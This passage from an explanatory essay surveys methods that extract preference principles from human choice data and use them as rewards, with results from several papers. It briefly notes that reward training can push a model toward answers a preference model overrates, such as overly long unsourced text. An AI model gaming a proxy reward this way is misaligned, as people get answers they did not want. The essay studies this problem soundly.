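Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had a language model write down principles that could explain the recorded choices. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a method from 2022 in which people write the principles (a "constitution") and a model judges answers by them. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgements and work back to the principles:

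1. For each pair, the model sees both answers and the recorded choice, and proposes rules such as "select the more polite output". One of its two prompts asks only for bad traits, so that unflattering rules also get onto the list.
2. A clustering program groups similar rules, and the system keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each rule to every pair. It votes for one of the answers or marks the rule as irrelevant.
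4. The system drops rules that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs or that don't help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the best, usually five.
5. The model receives these principles and chooses between the answers in each pair. The score is the share of recorded choices it reproduces.

Because each rule votes separately, a false rule can't get credit for other rules' right answers, as it can in Hypotheses-to-Theories.

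The table compares the model's unaided choices with its choices under the principles, averaged over six runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed every step for the artificial choices, and GPT-4o did so for the others.

| Recorded choices | Pairs scored | Reproduced unaided | Reproduced with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial: cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry | 30 | 37.8% | 86.7% |
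| Artificial: truthful, helpful and polite answers | 30 | 100% | 92.2% |
| Artificial: the same, reversed | 30 | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval: majority of four people | 65 | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 65 | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| PRISM: group A | 30 | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM: group B | 80 | 57.1% | 61.5% |

Only the AlpacaEval scores come from held-out pairs. The principles didn't help with the ordinary AlpacaEval choices, because GPT-4o already judged much as the annotators did. They helped a great deal with the reversed choices, but reversing GPT-4o's unaided answers would have matched 72.3% of them, more than the principles did. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can push the model into an "opposite persona" that also reverses choices the principles don't cover. A good score therefore doesn't show that each principle matters.

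The PRISM groups are people from two regions who had unusual opinions of particular language models. Group A's principles favoured concise answers, while group B's often favoured more detail. With either group's principles, the model predicted the other group's choices less accurately than it did unaided, which suggests that the principles captured a real difference between the groups.

Findeis and colleagues also wrote principles for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The share of reproduced choices rose from 83.3% to 93.1% for one user and from 88.9% to 94.4% for the other. But these users had made only 12 and 9 choices, so the gains amount to about one choice and half a choice.

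### Two rules that agree on 180 of 200 pairs

Different sets of principles can reproduce the same choices, just as different programs can fit the same examples. Findeis and colleagues point this out, and add that even when a principle reproduces an annotator's choices, the annotator may not have used it.

Suppose somebody has compared 200 pairs of answers, and a model proposes two rules: "prefers answers that cite a source" and "prefers longer answers". Answers with sources tend to be longer, so the rules favour the same answer in 180 pairs. The results might look like this:

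| Pairs | Number | Choices that fit the source rule | Choices that fit the length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules agree | 180 | 150 | 150 |
| Rules disagree | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| All | 200 | 164 (82%) | 156 (78%) |

Both rules look good, and all of the difference between them comes from 20 pairs. If the person had chosen at random on those 20, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time. So 200 recorded choices are not enough to tell which rule is better.

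Another 200 pairs of the same kind would add only about 20 on which the rules disagree. It would be quicker to write 20 new pairs, each with a short answer that cites a source and a longer one that doesn't. If the person again picked the answer with the source 14 times, the total would be 28 out of 40, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time. In Chan and Cotterell's terms, if both rules are equally likely and the person always follows one of them, each new pair yields one bit, compared with an average of 0.1 bits for a pair like the original ones.

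These new pairs show which feature the person favors when the two conflict. Testing whether the person cares about sources at all would also require pairs of equal length in which only one answer cites a source.

The choice of rule matters most when somebody uses it for training. A language model that learns to satisfy the length rule may produce long answers without sources, which were rare among the original pairs. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes the general problem that preference data cover a limited range of answers, and outside that range training can favour answers that the preference model overrates. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests language models for a similar confusion by using options that pair a value with a shallow preference and checking which one a model generalizes.

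### Using extracted rules as rewards

*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) uses extracted rules directly in training. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, received 256 pairs of answers, each with the preferred one marked, and explained each preference. It then extracted rules from its reasoning and merged duplicates, which typically left 1% to 2% of the original rules.

During training, a smaller model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, judges whether an answer satisfies each rule. The reward depends on the share of rules satisfied:

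```
rule reward = 10 × (rules satisfied / number of rules) − 7.5
```

An answer that satisfies 18 of 20 rules would get 1.5. The system adds this to an ordinary reward model's score and subtracts a penalty if the language model drifts too far from its starting point.

Wang and Xiong trained Llama 3 8B this way and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0. A language model judged the answers, and the score corrects for its bias toward long ones. The trained model's corrected win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.8% for the best method without rules. On a test closer to the training data, the gain was only about one percentage point.

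The gain may not come from the extracted rules. Wang and Xiong also added, by hand, an instruction that the judging model count a rule as satisfied only if the answer was concise. Two reduced versions that lacked this requirement, the scaling of the reward, or both had win rates of 14.5% and 16.5%, slightly below the best method without rules.

The training data came from UltraFeedback, where language models, not people, generated the preference labels. The rules therefore describe the models' labels, and they describe people's preferences only to the extent that the two match.

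The judging model also doesn't always give the same verdict. When Wang and Xiong had it judge the same answers 100 times with some randomness, on average about 83% of its verdicts on a rule agreed with the majority. They consider this consistent enough, and they turned the randomness off during training. But if about one verdict in six differs from the majority, the rules are probably vague or hard to apply.

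A reward written as a program avoids this inconsistency. In *Eureka* (2023), an early example, GPT-4 wrote reward functions in code for simulated robots. These functions matched or beat human-written ones on every task in the Isaac set and on 15 of 20 in the Dexterity set. Most correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards, so different reward functions can lead to good performance on the same task.

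For the two rules about answers, a reward function could look like this:

```
def reward(answer):
    return cites_source(answer) + 0.002 * word_count(answer)
```

If `cites_source` returns 1 or 0, citing a source adds as much to the score as 500 words. A 900-word answer without a source therefore scores 1.8, while a 300-word answer with one scores 1.6. Running the function shows that it works and always applies the same trade-off, and anyone can compare its scores with recorded choices. Running it doesn't show whether the person would give up a source for 500 more words, or would count an invented reference as a source. A simulator can measure whether a robot completed its task, but not whether readers got the answer they wanted.

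### One principle, different verdicts

Principles in plain words need an interpreter, which here is usually a language model. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much depends on the interpreter. A list of principles doesn't determine which answer to prefer when one principle favours answer A and another favours answer B. A language model with the list in its prompt settles such conflicts in its own way, perhaps using preferences that aren't on the list.

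For comparison, Clifford and colleagues had each principle vote separately and chose the answer with the most votes. Across three datasets and six model setups, the model and the majority vote picked the same answer only 73.4% of the time, although they used the same principles. The model matched 64.5% of the recorded choices, and the vote matched 60.7%.

Better principles reduced the gap between the vote and the model. In a refinement loop called ICAI+, a model rewrites mediocre principles after seeing cases where they succeeded and failed. With the revised principles, the vote reproduced 64.6% of choices and the model 65.5%. Counting votes is therefore almost as accurate when the principles are good, and it restores a fixed procedure for combining them that anyone can check.

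The votes still come from a model, so even a principle that looks clear doesn't determine the vote by itself. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that models interpret the same words differently. But a single model agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time on repeated runs, so much of the disagreement may come from inconsistency within each model.

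### Choices that a person might disown

A rule can reproduce people's choices because it describes a bias. To look for such rules, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidates, picked out suspicious ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 choices. The rule "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" was relevant to about 97% of the pairs in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and matched 57% to 58% of those choices. A rule favoring numbered lists matched 62% to 73% of choices across three datasets, but was relevant to fewer pairs.

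Few people would say they want overly long answers. People may have chosen long answers because these contained more information, which is the problem of the two rules again, or length may have swayed them without their noticing. The rule passes a check against the data in both cases, and a model trained on the choices may learn to write overly long answers.

Some recorded choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Rules extracted before and after this filtering could therefore differ, and neither version of the data is obviously the right one.

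Accuracy on held-out choices is a poor way to detect such problems. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10% of a reward model's training pairs. The model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Asking whether a rule is theirs

Another way to check a rule about someone's preferences is to ask them whether they accept it. An expert's agreement doesn't make a factual claim true, but a person's considered agreement is part of what makes a preference theirs. They can also reject a rule that predicts their choices well. For example, they may admit that they tend to pick long answers but would rather not get them.

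The person may also know things that the choices don't reveal. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The choice could reflect a preference for small classes or for names early in the alphabet. One question would rule out the second explanation, but doing so from choices alone might take a long time.

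Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this kind of feedback with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A language model first reduced the possible reasons to ten named dimensions for each task, such as "privacy" or "emotional depth". Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what it suggested and could confirm or remove them. Others could correct each statement on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

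Confirming or removing statements improved predictions of the person's other choices by 4.5 percentage points for dilemmas, but for films accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The five-level scale improved predictions by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 points for films. In all four cases, participants preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback, even though confirming or removing statements about films hadn't improved predictions. People may like a description because it repeats what they have just confirmed, so their endorsement of a rule can't replace testing it on their choices.

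Wu found stronger reasons for doubt. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. For four of each person's choices, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants didn't notice 91% of these swaps, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. One participant picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" for a detail that only the rejected answer contained.

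Wu also recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

Other studies found that people know more about themselves than this suggests. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weights people said they gave to each feature of the options with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, where 1 would be a perfect match. Between a third and a half of participants also gave a fully correct description of how they chose, two to three times as many as expected from guessing. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, earlier such comparisons typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

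These results are compatible because they concern different questions. Wu's participants had to explain a single choice between unfamiliar texts, and many may have had no strong preference. The correlations come from repeated choices between options with a few clear features. People therefore seem more reliable about what generally matters to them than about why they made a particular choice, which is a reason to ask them about rules. But Wu's participants also accepted a false statement about themselves because the page presented it as fact, and a rule introduced as "what we learned about you" could have the same effect. Including some rules that contradict a person's choices would show how readily that person agrees with any rule.

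In the example with 200 pairs, suppose the person endorses the source rule and rejects the length rule. If they then choose the cited answer in most of the new pairs, their choices match what they said. If they keep choosing the longer answer, more comparisons will only confirm that habit and won't settle whether the system should give them what they pick or what they say they want. The person has the best claim to make that decision.
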